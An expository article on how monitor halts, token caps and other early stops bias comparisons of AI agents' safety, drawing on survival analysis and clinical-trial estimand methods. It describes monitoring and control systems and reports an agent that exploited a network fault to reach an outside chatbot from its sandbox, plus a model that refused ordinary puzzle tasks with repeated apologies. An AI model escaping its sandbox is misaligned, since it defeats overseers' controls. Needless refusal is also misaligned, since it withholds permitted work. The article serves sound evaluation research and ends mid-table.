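# Censoring and Truncation Bias When Oversight Ends AI Agents' Episodes Early

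## Episodes, oversight and incomplete records

Censoring and truncation are two ways that data about whether and when something happens can be incomplete. For example, if a patient moves abroad in the third year of a five-year trial, the doctors know only that the patient was alive at the last visit, so the patient's record is censored. If a specialist clinic studies everyone who reaches it, its data are truncated because people who died sooner are never included.

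When testers cut an AI agent's run short, they don't learn what it would have done next. For example, if a monitoring program halts an agent at its fortieth action because the action looked dangerous, testers never see the forty-first. A few such gaps do little harm, but if monitors halt one agent more often than another, or at different points, a comparison based on the remaining records can rank the wrong agent higher.

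### One run of one agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task step by step, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described one such loop in a study of 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string, the "flag", hidden in a computer system. The agent works in a sealed-off Linux machine with a command shell, a Python tool, two tools for taking programs apart and a tool for submitting flags. It first receives a message about its role and another with the task. The model then writes a message, usually including a tool call. The software runs the call, adds the output to the conversation and asks the model for its next message. If the model writes a message without a tool call, the software inserts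 a line urging it to carry on. The loop ends when the agent submits the correct flag, when the conversation exceeds the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in), or when the model has used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from its start to its natural end or to a stop. Its *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions, and a *prefix* is the part of the trajectory up to a given step. The *continuation* is what the agent does, or would have done, after a prefix. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible next action for every prefix. The model, instructions, tools and sampling settings all shape the policy, so the same model may follow a different policy when given a new system message. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that watches an episode and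 can intervene, and a *stop* is an intervention that ends an episode before its natural end. The limits set by the context window and the token budget also count as stops, so the puzzle runs could be incomplete without a monitor.

Most of AISI's trajectories ran to between 100 and 800 messages. Those under 100 tended to be successful, because a correct flag ends the run. If a monitor halted runs for misbehaviour, a short record would instead suggest that the agent had misbehaved.

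### What can end an episode

| What ends the run | Does it depend on the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Natural completion | Yes, but it hides nothing: the agent has finished |
| A fixed budget of steps, tokens, time or money | No, on the budget's own clock; on any other clock it can |
| A monitor's halt | Yes, by design |
| A human operator | Usually; not if the operator simply needs the machine |
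| A shutdown of the whole job | Yes for the episode that set it off, much less for the others |
| A failure of the harness (the software that runs the agent) or of its parser | Sometimes: garbled tool calls cause some failures, network outages cause others |
| The agent giving up | Yes |
| A red-team rule that ends the test at the first successful attack | Yes: the event under study is itself the trigger |

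An *administrative stop* is fixed in advance, regardless of what the agent does. A stop is *informative* if its timing is related to what would have happened next, and informative stops are the ones that bias comparisons. Stops that depend on the agent's behaviour are usually informative, because past behaviour helps predict later behaviour, but there are exceptions. For example, if a monitor halts runs for swearing, and swearing is unrelated to whether a run would have found its flag, the stops are not informative.

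A cap of 2.5 million tokens gives every agent the same number of tokens, but a wordy agent can take fewer actions within it than a terse one. In AISI's study, the median commentary message of three models ran to nearly 1,000 characters, against 100 or less for the others. Context window limits are less uniform still, because the size of the window depends on the model. One of the nine models had a shorter window than the rest, which AISI gives as part of the reason that model's transcript lengths followed a different pattern.

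It is hard to tell from a record of this kind when a model gave up. After a first attempt, some of AISI's models declared a puzzle impossible or asked the user for help, and one thanked its reader and wrote goodbye, but the software kept prompting them. Another model refused outright. About 30 per cent of its transcripts were some 800 messages long, and 95 per cent of its messages in those were variants of an apology for being unable to comply. None of these runs ended with a flag, so each ended at a limit, and an analyst who looked only at the cause of ending would think the models had kept trying and failed.

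### Halting a whole job

A stop at a leading laboratory can affect far more than the episode that prompted it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI monitors all output of its frontier models in research, and if a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the work automatically.

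OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research workload that draws on a model, including the sampling of agents for training and evaluation. The system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and when that job next requests model output, the inference engine checks its permission and refuses. A job may contain many episodes. The episode that raised the alarm stops because of what its agent did, but the others in the job stop too, even though their agents may have done nothing unusual. These other episodes are not a random sample, because they share a model, and often a type of task, with the one that raised the alarm. Control Room also refuses all requests if it breaks down, and those stops are unrelated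 to any agent's conduct.

The delay between alarm and halt can be much longer than 35 seconds. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September 2026 an agent on a training task involving search used a fault in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, which kept many unrelated episodes from running.

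### What Inspect records when a run is cut short

UK AISI ran its puzzles in Inspect, its software framework for evaluating language models, which calls an episode a "sample". AISI's *Setting Limits* explains how to cap a sample's clock time, working time, messages, turns (single generations by the model), tokens or cost, or add a custom limit. When a sample hits a cap, Inspect treats this as an early exit, not an error, and scores whatever output exists at that moment, nearly always as "incorrect".

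That verdict is right about whether the agent solves the puzzle within the budget, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent could solve it at all. In a safety test, the same early exit would bias the result in the agent's favour, because a scorer that searches the trajectory for a forbidden action finds none if the run ended before the agent took one.

The choice of cap also affects which agents get cut off. One turn often produces several messages, so an agent that makes many tool calls at once reaches a message cap in fewer turns. Under a cost cap, the cutoff depends on the model's prices. At the example prices in AISI's documentation, two dollars buys 4 million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna and 200,000 from Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaving input tokens aside. Inspect logs the number of turns for each sample, along with any token limit, how that limit counts tokens and the amount used, so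 an analyst can at least work out where a run stopped in turns and tokens. Some caps do not end the episode. When a sub-agent that the main agent calls as a tool exceeds its own limit, Inspect reports this to the main model and lets the sample continue.

UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes a setting in which a human reviews each tool call in Inspect and can approve it, reject it or terminate the episode. Termination therefore depends on the agent's latest proposed action. If a scorer then treats the partial episode like any other short sample, the score does not distinguish a run that a person halted in alarm from one that ran out of tokens. After a rejection the episode continues, but the rest of the trajectory reflects both the agent's and the approver's decisions.

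Approval also takes time. Inspect excludes this wait from the working-time cap, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* documents a function that lets testers exclude other waits, such as the time a monitor takes to run. The clock-time cap still includes these waits. An agent whose calls need long scrutiny therefore gets fewer steps under the same clock-time cap, so oversight shortens its episode even if the overseer never halts it.

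Errors follow separate rules. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, the first sample that raises an error immediately fails the whole evaluation by default. A tester can instead tolerate a set number or share of errors, retry the sample, or score it as it stands. Inspect counts refusals, and UK AISI's *eval logs* describes an option that makes a refusal fail the sample. The same conduct may therefore appear as a low score under one configuration and as an error under another.

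Inspect also has an experimental feature for monitors that watch an agent's steps. A wrapper called "observe_only" makes them record without acting. The tester can then see when a monitor flagged a possible problem and what the agent did next, which the monitor would have prevented if it had acted.

### Event time, stop time and hazard

Let *T* be the step at which the event of interest would happen if nothing interrupted the agent. The event might be the correct flag, or the first forbidden action. Let *C* be the step at which a stop would end the run. The analyst observes

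*Z* = min(*T*, *C*)

together with an indicator Δ, which equals 1 if the event came first (*T* ≤ *C*) and 0 if the stop did. Suppose one agent submits the correct flag at step 60. Then *Z* = 60, Δ = 1, and the analyst knows *T*. Another agent exhausts its tokens at step 400 without a flag. Then *Z* = 400 and Δ = 0, and the analyst knows only that *T* is greater than 400. It might have been 401.

*T* depends on the question as well as the episode. The run that ended at step 60, when the agent found the flag, is complete if the question is when the agent solves the puzzle. If the question is when the agent first tries to leave its sandbox, and it had not yet tried, the same run is censored, because solving the puzzle ended it. *C* is the time when the run actually ended. In OpenAI's September case, the run ended hours after the alert, so what the agent did in between counts as observed.

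If an agent completes its task without ever doing anything forbidden, *T* is infinite and the record is complete. Entering such a run with Δ = 0 at its last step wrongly treats the forbidden action as still to come at some unknown time. The data file should therefore have separate labels for "event", "stop" and "finished without event", even though the textbook indicator has only two values.

Two functions describe how *T* varies over many episodes. The *survival function* is the probability that the event has not happened by the end of step *t*:

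*S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*)

The *hazard* is the probability that the event happens at step *t*, given that it has not happened before and the episode is still running:

*h*(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*, *C* ≥ *t*)

If 150 episodes are still running at step 40 and three agents commit their first violation at that step, the estimated hazard is 3/150, or 0.02. To get through *t* steps without the event an agent has to get through each of them in turn, which gives

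*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

If the hazard is 0.02 at every step, *S*(50) is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36. Even with this small risk per step, the event has occurred in nearly two thirds of episodes by step 50.

The product formula estimates the hazard only from episodes still running, but *S*(*t*) describes all episodes as they would have gone without stops. The formula therefore assumes that, at each step, the remaining episodes are as likely to produce the event as the stopped episodes would have been. This holds if *T* and *C* are independent. A competent monitor violates the assumption by design, because it stops the episodes that look most likely to go wrong.

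### Censoring, statistical truncation and the "truncated" flag

*Censoring* means that an episode is in the record but what happens after some step is unknown. *Statistical truncation* means that whole episodes are missing from the record because of how they went. Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes. Eighty finish, eight of them with a violation, and a monitor halts the other 20 before any violation. If the halted runs stay in the file, they are censored, and the analyst can see that 20 outcomes are unknown and can use the steps recorded before each halt. If the logging software saves only finished runs, the file holds 80 complete episodes with a violation rate of 10 per cent, and the analyst can't tell from it that another 20 were run.

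Analysts can turn censored data into truncated data by cleaning it. Deleting every sample that raised an error has this effect if some agents cause more errors than others. AISI's refusing model spent roughly 30 per cent of its attempts on apologies, so AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it had not attempted. Dropping those runs would have given a cleaner pass rate, but only for the puzzles the model was willing to attempt. Episodes can also be missing because they never began. UK AISI's *Early Stopping* describes rules in Inspect that skip samples before they start.

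Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, uses "truncated" in a different sense from statistics. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, returns two flags after every step. "Terminated" means that the episode reached an end defined by the task, such as a won game or a fallen robot. "Truncated" means that something outside the task, most often a time limit, cut the episode off. A statistician would call that episode censored, because the steps before the cut are still recorded. Learning algorithms need this distinction to decide whether to estimate the reward that would have followed the last recorded state.

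## What a comparison of agents can measure when some episodes are stopped

An *estimand* is the quantity that researchers want a comparison to estimate. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), they should define it before they collect data. When every episode runs to its natural end, the estimand can be as simple as "the share of episodes that end in harm". Once a monitor stops some episodes, that phrase has several meanings, and which agent is safer can depend on the meaning used.

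### Two agents and one monitor

Suppose agents A and B each run 1,000 episodes under the same monitor. Halfway through, 20 per cent of A's episodes and 5 per cent of B's show a warning sign, such as an attempt to open a password file. For both agents, half of the episodes with a warning sign end in harm if nobody interferes. Of the episodes without one, 5 per cent of A's and 8 per cent of B's end in harm. Harm occurs only in the second half of an episode. At the halfway point, the monitor stops a random 90 per cent of the episodes with a warning sign and lets all the others continue. Neither agent behaves differently when monitored.

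| Expected number of episodes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 200 | 50 |
| Warned and stopped | 180 | 45 |
| Warned, not stopped | 20 | 5 |
| Warned, not stopped, ending in harm | 10 | 2.5 |
| Unwarned | 800 | 950 |
| Unwarned, ending in harm | 40 | 76 |

These figures are averages over many repetitions, which is why a half appears. Agent A shows the warning sign four times as often as agent B, but it is safer than B in the episodes where no sign appears.

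### Intercurrent events

Drug trials have a similar problem. Patients stop taking a drug because of its side effects, take a second medicine, or die of something else before a doctor can measure the outcome. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, calls these *intercurrent events* in its E9(R1) guideline, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). They are events after the start of treatment that affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist.

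ICH distinguishes these events from missing data. A cancer patient who switches drugs has had an intercurrent event, and the researchers must decide what they want to know about such patients. If the trial ends before a patient's outcome occurs, that outcome is missing data, which the researchers handle in the analysis. Similarly, a monitor's halt is an intercurrent event, while a log file lost in a disk failure is missing data.

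The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to the two agents, they give the following figures.

| ICH strategy | Quantity | A | B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Harm with oversight in place | 5.0% | 7.85% | A |
| Hypothetical | Harm had there been no stops | 14.0% | 10.1% | B |
| Composite variable | Harm or stop | 23.0% | 12.35% | B |
| While on treatment | Harms per 100 half-episodes run | 2.7 | 4.0 | A |
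| Principal stratum | Harm on tasks where neither agent would be stopped | Not determined | Not determined | Not determined |

### Harm with oversight in place

In 1,000 episodes under the monitor, A does harm in 50 (40 unwarned and 10 warned) and B does harm in 78.5 (76 unwarned and 2.5 warned). Counting a stopped episode as harmless is correct, because the agent took no further action.

The label "treatment policy" is debatable here. ICH says that this strategy generally can't handle terminal events such as death, because later measurements don't exist. Deng, Han and Zhou (2024), in *Inference for cumulative incidences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials*, also restrict it to events that leave the main outcome possible. They would classify the 5.0 per cent as "while on treatment", the probability that the outcome occurs before any intercurrent event. The label matters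 little for agents, because the policy being compared is "run this agent behind this monitor", and whether a stopped agent went on to do harm has a definite answer.

This estimand needs few assumptions. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call the corresponding contrast the *total effect* and show that a randomised trial with complete follow-up identifies it by design. They also show how it can mislead. If a hormone instantly killed every prostate cancer patient by heart failure, nobody who took it would die of prostate cancer, so its total effect on prostate cancer deaths would look protective. Likewise, an agent that set off the alarm in every episode would have a harm rate of zero if the monitor always reacted.

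Young and colleagues illustrate their methods with a trial of oestrogen therapy. Of 125 patients on a high dose, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 of the 127 patients on placebo. They advise reporting the effect on the competing event, here death from other causes, alongside the effect on the event of interest. For the agents, that means reporting the stop rates, 18.0 per cent for A and 4.5 per cent for B, next to the harm rates.

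### Harm had there been no stops

Without stops, agent A would do harm in 100 warned and 40 unwarned episodes, or 14.0 per cent of its episodes. Agent B would do harm in 25 warned and 76 unwarned episodes, or 10.1 per cent. The survival function *S*(*t*) also describes what would happen without stops.

However, "no stops" can describe more than one situation. ICH gives the example of a patient who hypothetically takes no additional medication, either because none is available or because the patient doesn't need any. Similarly, the monitor might make no stops because somebody has switched it off, which gives the rates above of 14.0 per cent for A and 10.1 per cent for B. Or it might make none because the agents never show the warning sign. If the warned episodes then went like the unwarned ones, the rates would be 5.0 per cent for A and 8.0 per cent for B, and the ranking would reverse.

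Deng and colleagues describe another hypothetical world, in which intercurrent events occur only as often in the treated group as in the control group. If the monitor stopped only 45 of A's episodes, the same number as for B, 155 of A's warned episodes would continue and A's harm rate would be 11.75 per cent, compared with 7.85 per cent for B. The formulas Deng and colleagues give assume that changing how often intercurrent events occur does not change the hazard of the main outcome. That assumption fails here, because each warned episode that the monitor does not stop raises the average hazard among the episodes still running.

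In medicine, the hypothetical strategy often requires an impossible intervention. Young and colleagues point out that nobody can run a study that prevents all deaths from other causes. Evaluators of agents, however, can use a sandbox in which the monitor records but doesn't act, although they could hardly allow this where the harm would be real. Even when episodes are stopped, an analyst can recover the 14.0 and 10.1 per cent by weighting, because the monitor lets a random one in ten warned episodes continue.

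The difference between an agent's harm rates with and without stops measures the monitor's value. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines the *policy gain* of a rule for intervening in an agent's run as the expected outcome under the rule minus the expected outcome without any intervention. The paper's interventions include reviews of tool calls, but the definition also covers stops. The monitor cuts agent A's harm rate by 9.0 percentage points and agent B's by 2.25. For both agents, it makes two stops for every harm it prevents.

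### Counting the stop as an outcome

A composite estimand treats the intercurrent event as part of the outcome. In ICH's example, a patient who quits a drug because of its toxicity counts as a treatment failure. For the agents, the outcome becomes "harm or stop", which happens in 230 of A's episodes and 123.5 of B's.

Young and colleagues note that when each of two events rules out the other, the effect on the composite is the sum of the effects on each event. A's harm rate is 2.85 points lower than B's and its stop rate is 13.5 points higher, so its composite rate is 10.65 points higher. Opposite effects can cancel out. In the oestrogen trial, 89 patients died in each group, so an analyst who looked only at total deaths would miss the difference in causes.

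The composite gives a stop the same weight as a harm, although half of the stopped episodes would have ended harmlessly. ICH asks that any score for an intercurrent event reflect how bad the event is for the patient. For the agents, if a harm has weight 1 and a stop has weight *w*, the weighted totals are 50 + 180*w* for A and 78.5 + 45*w* for B, which are equal at *w* ≈ 0.21. B is the better choice if a stop is more than about a fifth as bad as a harm.

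### Harm per half-episode run

The while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happens before the intercurrent event. One version divides each agent's harms by its total running time. A completes 1,000 first halves and 820 second halves, and causes 50 harms in those 1,820 half-episodes, or 2.7 per 100. B causes 78.5 harms in 1,955 half-episodes, or 4.0 per 100.

Without stops, the rates would be 7.0 for A and 5.05 for B. The monitor reverses this ranking by removing A's most dangerous second halves from the count. The rates also depend on the choice of unit. If the analyst leaves out the first halves, in which harm can't occur, the rates under the monitor are 6.1 per 100 for A and 8.2 per 100 for B.

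Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) object in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that "while on treatment" describes what to do with the data but does not specify the estimand. This objection is less serious for the ratio above, because we can define it as expected harms divided by expected half-episodes under the monitor. But A and B differ in both the outcome and the rate of intercurrent events, and Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026) observe in *Robust Evaluation of Treatment Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Truncation by Death* that such ratios obscure whether a treatment changes the first, the second, or both.

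### Tasks on which neither agent would be stopped

The principal stratum strategy restricts the population. With two treatments, each patient belongs to one of four *principal strata*, depending on whether the intercurrent event would happen under both treatments, neither, only the first, or only the second. For the agents, the natural choice is the tasks on which the monitor would stop neither A nor B. Both agents would run to the end on these tasks, so nobody has to guess what a stopped agent would have done.

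These tasks are hard to identify. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each patient in an ordinary trial receives only one of the treatments, so nobody sees whether the same patient would have given up the other. Similarly, if A and B each get their own 1,000 tasks from a common pool, the monitor would have stopped A on some of the 955 tasks that B runs to the end, but the record doesn't show which ones.

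Researchers often assume *monotonicity*, which here means that the monitor would stop A on every task where it would stop B. All of A's 820 unstopped episodes would then belong to the stratum, and A's harm rate in it would be 50/820, or 6.1 per cent. Of B's 955 unstopped episodes, 820 would belong to the stratum, and the other 135 would be on tasks where the monitor would stop A. If all of B's 78.5 harms fell among the 820, B's rate in the stratum would be 9.6 per cent. But tasks where the monitor would stop A may be hard for B too. If 40 of B's harms fell among the 135, B's rate in the stratum would be 4.7 per cent, making it the safer agent there.

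One of the two estimation methods that Zhou and colleagues describe fills this gap with another assumption, *principal ignorability*. For the agents, this assumption would mean that, among tasks with the same recorded features, B does equally well whether or not the monitor would have stopped A. ICH warns that simply comparing the patients in each group who had no intercurrent event is very difficult to justify. For the agents, that comparison would be 6.1 against 8.2 per cent.

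Evaluators can also run both agents on the same tasks. The nearest medical equivalent is a cross-over trial, in which each patient takes both treatments in turn. *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* (2023) describes such a trial in which Qu and colleagues found that monotonicity did not hold well for either of two intercurrent events.

Running both agents on every task would show on which tasks the monitor stopped neither agent in that run. It might stop one of them in another run, because agents act partly at random, as does the monitor in the example. If both agents show the warning sign on the same task and the monitor draws separately for each, there is a 9 per cent chance that it lets A continue and stops B, which violates monotonicity. The evaluator would have to fix all these random draws in advance to determine which stratum a task belongs to.

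Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy is controversial and take no side. Hernán and colleagues see no direct use for it in decisions, because nobody can pick out the members of a stratum in the real world. The same objection applies to agents, because an operator can't pick out the tasks on which the monitor would stop neither agent and send only those to A. A comparison within a recognisable type of task, such as database queries, is more useful because the operator can send A only tasks of that type.

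### Which decision needs which estimand

Hernán and colleagues criticise E9(R1) for starting from a list of intercurrent events. They would start from the decision and write out the compared strategies in full, as in a trial protocol. For an agent, such a strategy would include the monitor, its threshold and what happens after a stop.

A company that wants to run one of the agents behind its existing monitor needs the harm rate with oversight in place, which is lower for A. But if the monitor stopped only 52 per cent of warned episodes, both agents would do harm in 8.8 per cent of episodes, and if it stopped fewer, B would be safer. A developer that plans to release a model's weights, or to sell the agent to customers who have no monitor, needs the harm rate without stops, which is lower for B.

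Harm or stop is the better measure when an interrupted job is itself a serious loss, as in a long data migration that nobody can resume. 87.65 per cent of B's episodes finish without harm or a stop, compared with 77.0 per cent of A's. Harm per half-episode is useful to a manager staffing an incident team for a fixed amount of running time. In 10,000 half-episodes, the team should expect about 275 incidents from A or 402 from B. A company deciding whether to pay for the monitor needs the policy gain.

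### Which censoring events have to be imagined away

Researchers in causal inference often define an outcome as what would have happened if nothing had cut the record short. Wen, Sarvet and Young (2025), in *On treating right-censoring events like treatments*, show that a well-defined estimand doesn't require this. They consider a strategy *g* and an indicator *Y*ₖ, which equals 1 if a person is still alive at time *k*. For agents, let *Y*ₖ equal 1 if the agent has done no harm by step *k*. They then distinguish two estimands:

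Ψ₁ = E(*Y*ₖ under *g*, with every event that ends observation prevented)

Ψ₂ = E(*Y*ₖ under *g*, with those events left to happen as they do)

A censoring event is called a *nuisance* event if the researcher's question doesn't involve preventing it, and *non-nuisance* if it does.

Suppose a disk failure erases the second half of the log for each of 100 randomly chosen episodes of B, while B and the monitor keep running normally. An operator who asks about harm with oversight in place isn't asking about a world without disk failures, so the failure is a nuisance event. The missing outcomes still exist, and the operator may find them in another machine's logs, much as medical researchers can trace deaths through a national register. Even without them, the other 900 episodes give an unbiased estimate of B's 7.85 per cent.

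If an evaluator asks how much harm agents would do without stops, a monitor's halt is non-nuisance censoring, and the evaluator has to say how the halts would be prevented, for instance by letting the monitor record without acting. If the question is about harm with oversight in place, the halt doesn't censor anything. By Young and colleagues' definition, an event censors only if it leaves the later outcomes of interest unknown, and a halted agent is known to do no more harm in that episode.

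Departures from the strategy are also more than a nuisance, and the strategy's rules determine which stops count as departures. Hernán and colleagues contrast two patients who stop taking a drug, one because of serious side effects and the other because he dislikes his doctor. If the protocol tells patients to stop when they have serious side effects, only the second has departed from it. Likewise, if the strategy is "run B behind this monitor", a halt under the monitor's usual rule is part of the strategy, but an operator who kills the run to free up the machine departs from it.

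Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ are equal if nothing ends observation early, or if the events that end it have no effect of their own on the outcome. In simulations by Wen and colleagues with ten million people and five time points, the two estimands matched when censoring had no effect on survival and diverged when it lowered survival. The gap was wider when about 56 per cent of people were censored by the last time point than when about 28 per cent were. The disk failure would cause such a gap if it also broke the tools B was using.

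Wen and colleagues warn that a researcher who intends to estimate Ψ₂ may unknowingly use a method that estimates Ψ₁. When the monitor's halts are the events that end observation, A's chance of finishing without harm is 86 per cent under Ψ₁ and 95 per cent under Ψ₂. An analyst makes this mistake by correcting A's record for censoring and then reporting 14.0 per cent as its harm rate with the monitor in place.

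## How early stops distort comparisons, and what the data show without assumptions

In the worked example, agent B is safer than agent A when no episodes are stopped early, with a harm rate of 10.1 per cent against 14.0. A tester who has only the monitored record can easily reach the opposite conclusion, and running more episodes won't help.

### Unequal running time

The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to do harm. At a constant hazard of 1 per cent per step, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, by step 10 and 39.5 per cent by step 50. If a token cap stops a wordy agent at step 10 but lets an equally risky, terse agent reach step 50, the terse agent looks about four times as dangerous. Unequal running time can also make the riskier agent look safer. If the wordy agent's hazard were 3 per cent per step, it would do harm in 26.3 per cent of episodes by step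 10, which is still less than the terse agent's 39.5 per cent by step 50.

This mistake is common in drug safety reports. Analysts often divide the number of patients with a recorded side effect by the number of patients, regardless of how long the trial followed each one. Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, summarise a project that compared this proportion with an estimator that allows for different lengths of follow-up, using 186 types of side effect in 17 randomised trials. The average discrepancy was under 5 per cent, but in the worst cases the simple proportion understated the risk by a factor of three.

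Such errors don't always cancel out when a trial compares two groups. Rufibach and colleagues report that the simple proportion exaggerated the ratio of the two groups' risks by up to a factor of three.

Dividing harms by steps run corrects for differences in running time only if the hazard is constant across steps. If an agent needs 30 steps to find a customer database and then leaks it, any test that ends at step 20 will show a rate of zero harms per step. Scoring both agents at the same step removes the difference in running time, but not the effects of stops that target particular episodes.

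### Stops aimed at risky episodes

Stopping episodes at random would leave fewer completed episodes but would not distort the harm rate. If the monitor stopped 180 of A's 1,000 episodes at random, about 115 of the other 820 would end in harm, which is still 14.0 per cent. But the monitor in the example stops only episodes with a warning sign, which are ten times as likely to end in harm as A's other episodes, so only 20 of the 820 episodes that A completes had a warning sign.

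Completed episodes therefore become more misleading as the monitor stops more of the warned episodes. If it stopped half of them, the harm rate among completed episodes would be 10.0 per cent for A and 9.1 per cent for B. A would still correctly rank as more harmful, but most of the gap would be gone. If it stopped more than about 63 per cent, A would look safer than B.

### Dropping the stopped episodes

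At the example's 90 per cent, dropping the stopped episodes gives 6.1 per cent for A and 8.2 per cent for B, which reverses the true order. Scoring them as harmless gives 5.0 and 7.85 per cent, which also reverses it.

Dropping stopped episodes can distort results even when the stop is administrative, because hard tasks take longer and reach the cap more often. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a language model on 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model completed 163 tasks and reached the step cap on 145. Runs that reached the cap averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for completed runs, which suggests that the capped runs had harder tasks.

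The other 192 runs ended because the model produced output that the software couldn't parse. Raghu and colleagues left these out, reasoning that a model that garbles its output is probably less likely to succeed. That is a sound reason not to treat them as administrative stops, but without them the results describe only the 308 tasks on which the model's output stayed readable.

A tester can instead fill in the missing outcomes. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, trained two classifiers to predict from the steps taken so far whether a coding agent would solve its task. When either classifier was confident enough, the software ended the run and recorded the prediction as the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, this ended about 35 per cent of runs early, and 95 per cent of the predictions were right. The measured success rates of 16 agents changed by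 1.1 percentage points on average, and only three agents changed rank, by one place each.

These stops depend heavily on the agent's behaviour, but they distort the comparison little because the classifiers learned from complete runs by other agents. Those runs gave Shi and colleagues evidence about how similar prefixes continue. When a safety monitor has always halted suspicious episodes, there is no such evidence.

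### The selection problem as a causal graph

In the graph below, an arrow means that one thing affects another.

```
agent ───────────────► harm
  │                      ▲
  ▼                      │
warning sign ◄───── hidden cause
  │
  ▼
stop
```

The hidden cause could be task difficulty, which makes both a warning sign and harm more likely. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, drew a graph of this shape for a trial of an HIV drug. In their graph, the drug corresponds to the agent, symptoms to the warning sign, dropping out to the stop, and immune damage to the hidden cause. They left out the arrow from drug to outcome to show that a drug with no effect can appear to have one among the patients who stay in the trial.

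The same can happen to two equally safe agents. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and both agents do harm on 20 per cent of hard tasks and 2 per cent of easy ones, or 11 per cent overall. One agent is jumpy and the other is calm. The monitor stops the jumpy agent on 80 per cent of hard tasks and 10 per cent of easy ones, and the calm agent on 20 per cent of hard tasks and no easy ones. Out of 1,000 tasks each, the jumpy agent completes 100 hard and 450 easy tasks and does harm on 5.3 per cent of them. The calm agent completes 400 hard and 500 easy tasks and does harm on 10 per cent. The jumpy agent looks nearly twice as safe because the monitor has removed most of its hard tasks.

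Assigning tasks to agents at random doesn't prevent this, since the selection happens afterwards. Recording each task's difficulty does help here, because the two agents' harm rates match within the hard tasks and within the easy ones. Wen and colleagues state the general conditions for recovering the result that would have occurred without stops. Among episodes with the same recorded history, whether an episode is stopped must be unrelated to what would have happened otherwise, and every such history must have some chance of continuing. A monitor can violate the first condition if it reads something the log doesn't keep, such as the agent's private reasoning, and it violates the second if it halts every episode with a certain warning sign.

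### A monitor that reads one agent better than another

Monitors also recognise trouble better in some agents than in others. Suppose two agents would each do harm in 20 of 100 episodes. A monitor halts 16 of those episodes for the first agent and 8 for the second before the harm occurs, with no false alarms. The record then shows 4 harms for the first agent and 12 for the second, although they are equally dangerous. If the tester ranks the agents by alarms instead, the first looks twice as dangerous as the second.

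*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines whether a predictor of EarlyEval's design makes different errors for different models. The data were 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, and each test used models that were absent from the predictor's training data. For most pairs of models, the errors were similar. But when the predictor predicted success for gpt-5-mini, its confidence was typically about 14 percentage points higher than the model's actual success rate. When it predicted failure for claude-opus-4.6, its confidence was about 11 points too high. A tester who stopped runs based on these predictions and recorded the predictions as scores would overrate gpt-5-mini and underrate claude-opus-4.6.

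Both errors persisted when Cao varied the training models, the tasks and the stopping threshold. They did not reappear in a second benchmark, TerminalBench, where the predictor's confidence was never high enough to declare a success for gpt-5-mini. The errors therefore seem specific to particular agents and conditions. A tester can't tell from a monitor's good average accuracy whether the agent under test is one that the monitor misjudges.

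### Interventions that change what the agent does next

A monitor can also distort a comparison without ending any episode. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents with the same critic, a small 0.6-billion-parameter language model that predicts whether a run will fail. In the "rollback" version, the software undoes the agent's latest action and lets it try again. In the "append" version, the action stands, but the agent receives a warning that it may be heading for failure. Each agent had 15 steps per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

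The critic predicted failure well. Its AUROC, here the probability that it rates a random step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run, was 0.94 overall, ranging from 0.98 for the agent built on Qwen-3-8B to 0.90 for the one built on MiniMax-M2.1. Vasudev and colleagues also tested a calibrated version, with scores rescaled to match actual failure rates more closely. Calibration cut interventions by 71 per cent for GLM-4.7, 26 per cent for Qwen and only 3 per cent for MiniMax, so a single threshold produced very different amounts of interference.

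The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Rollback | Rollback, calibrated | Append | Append, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
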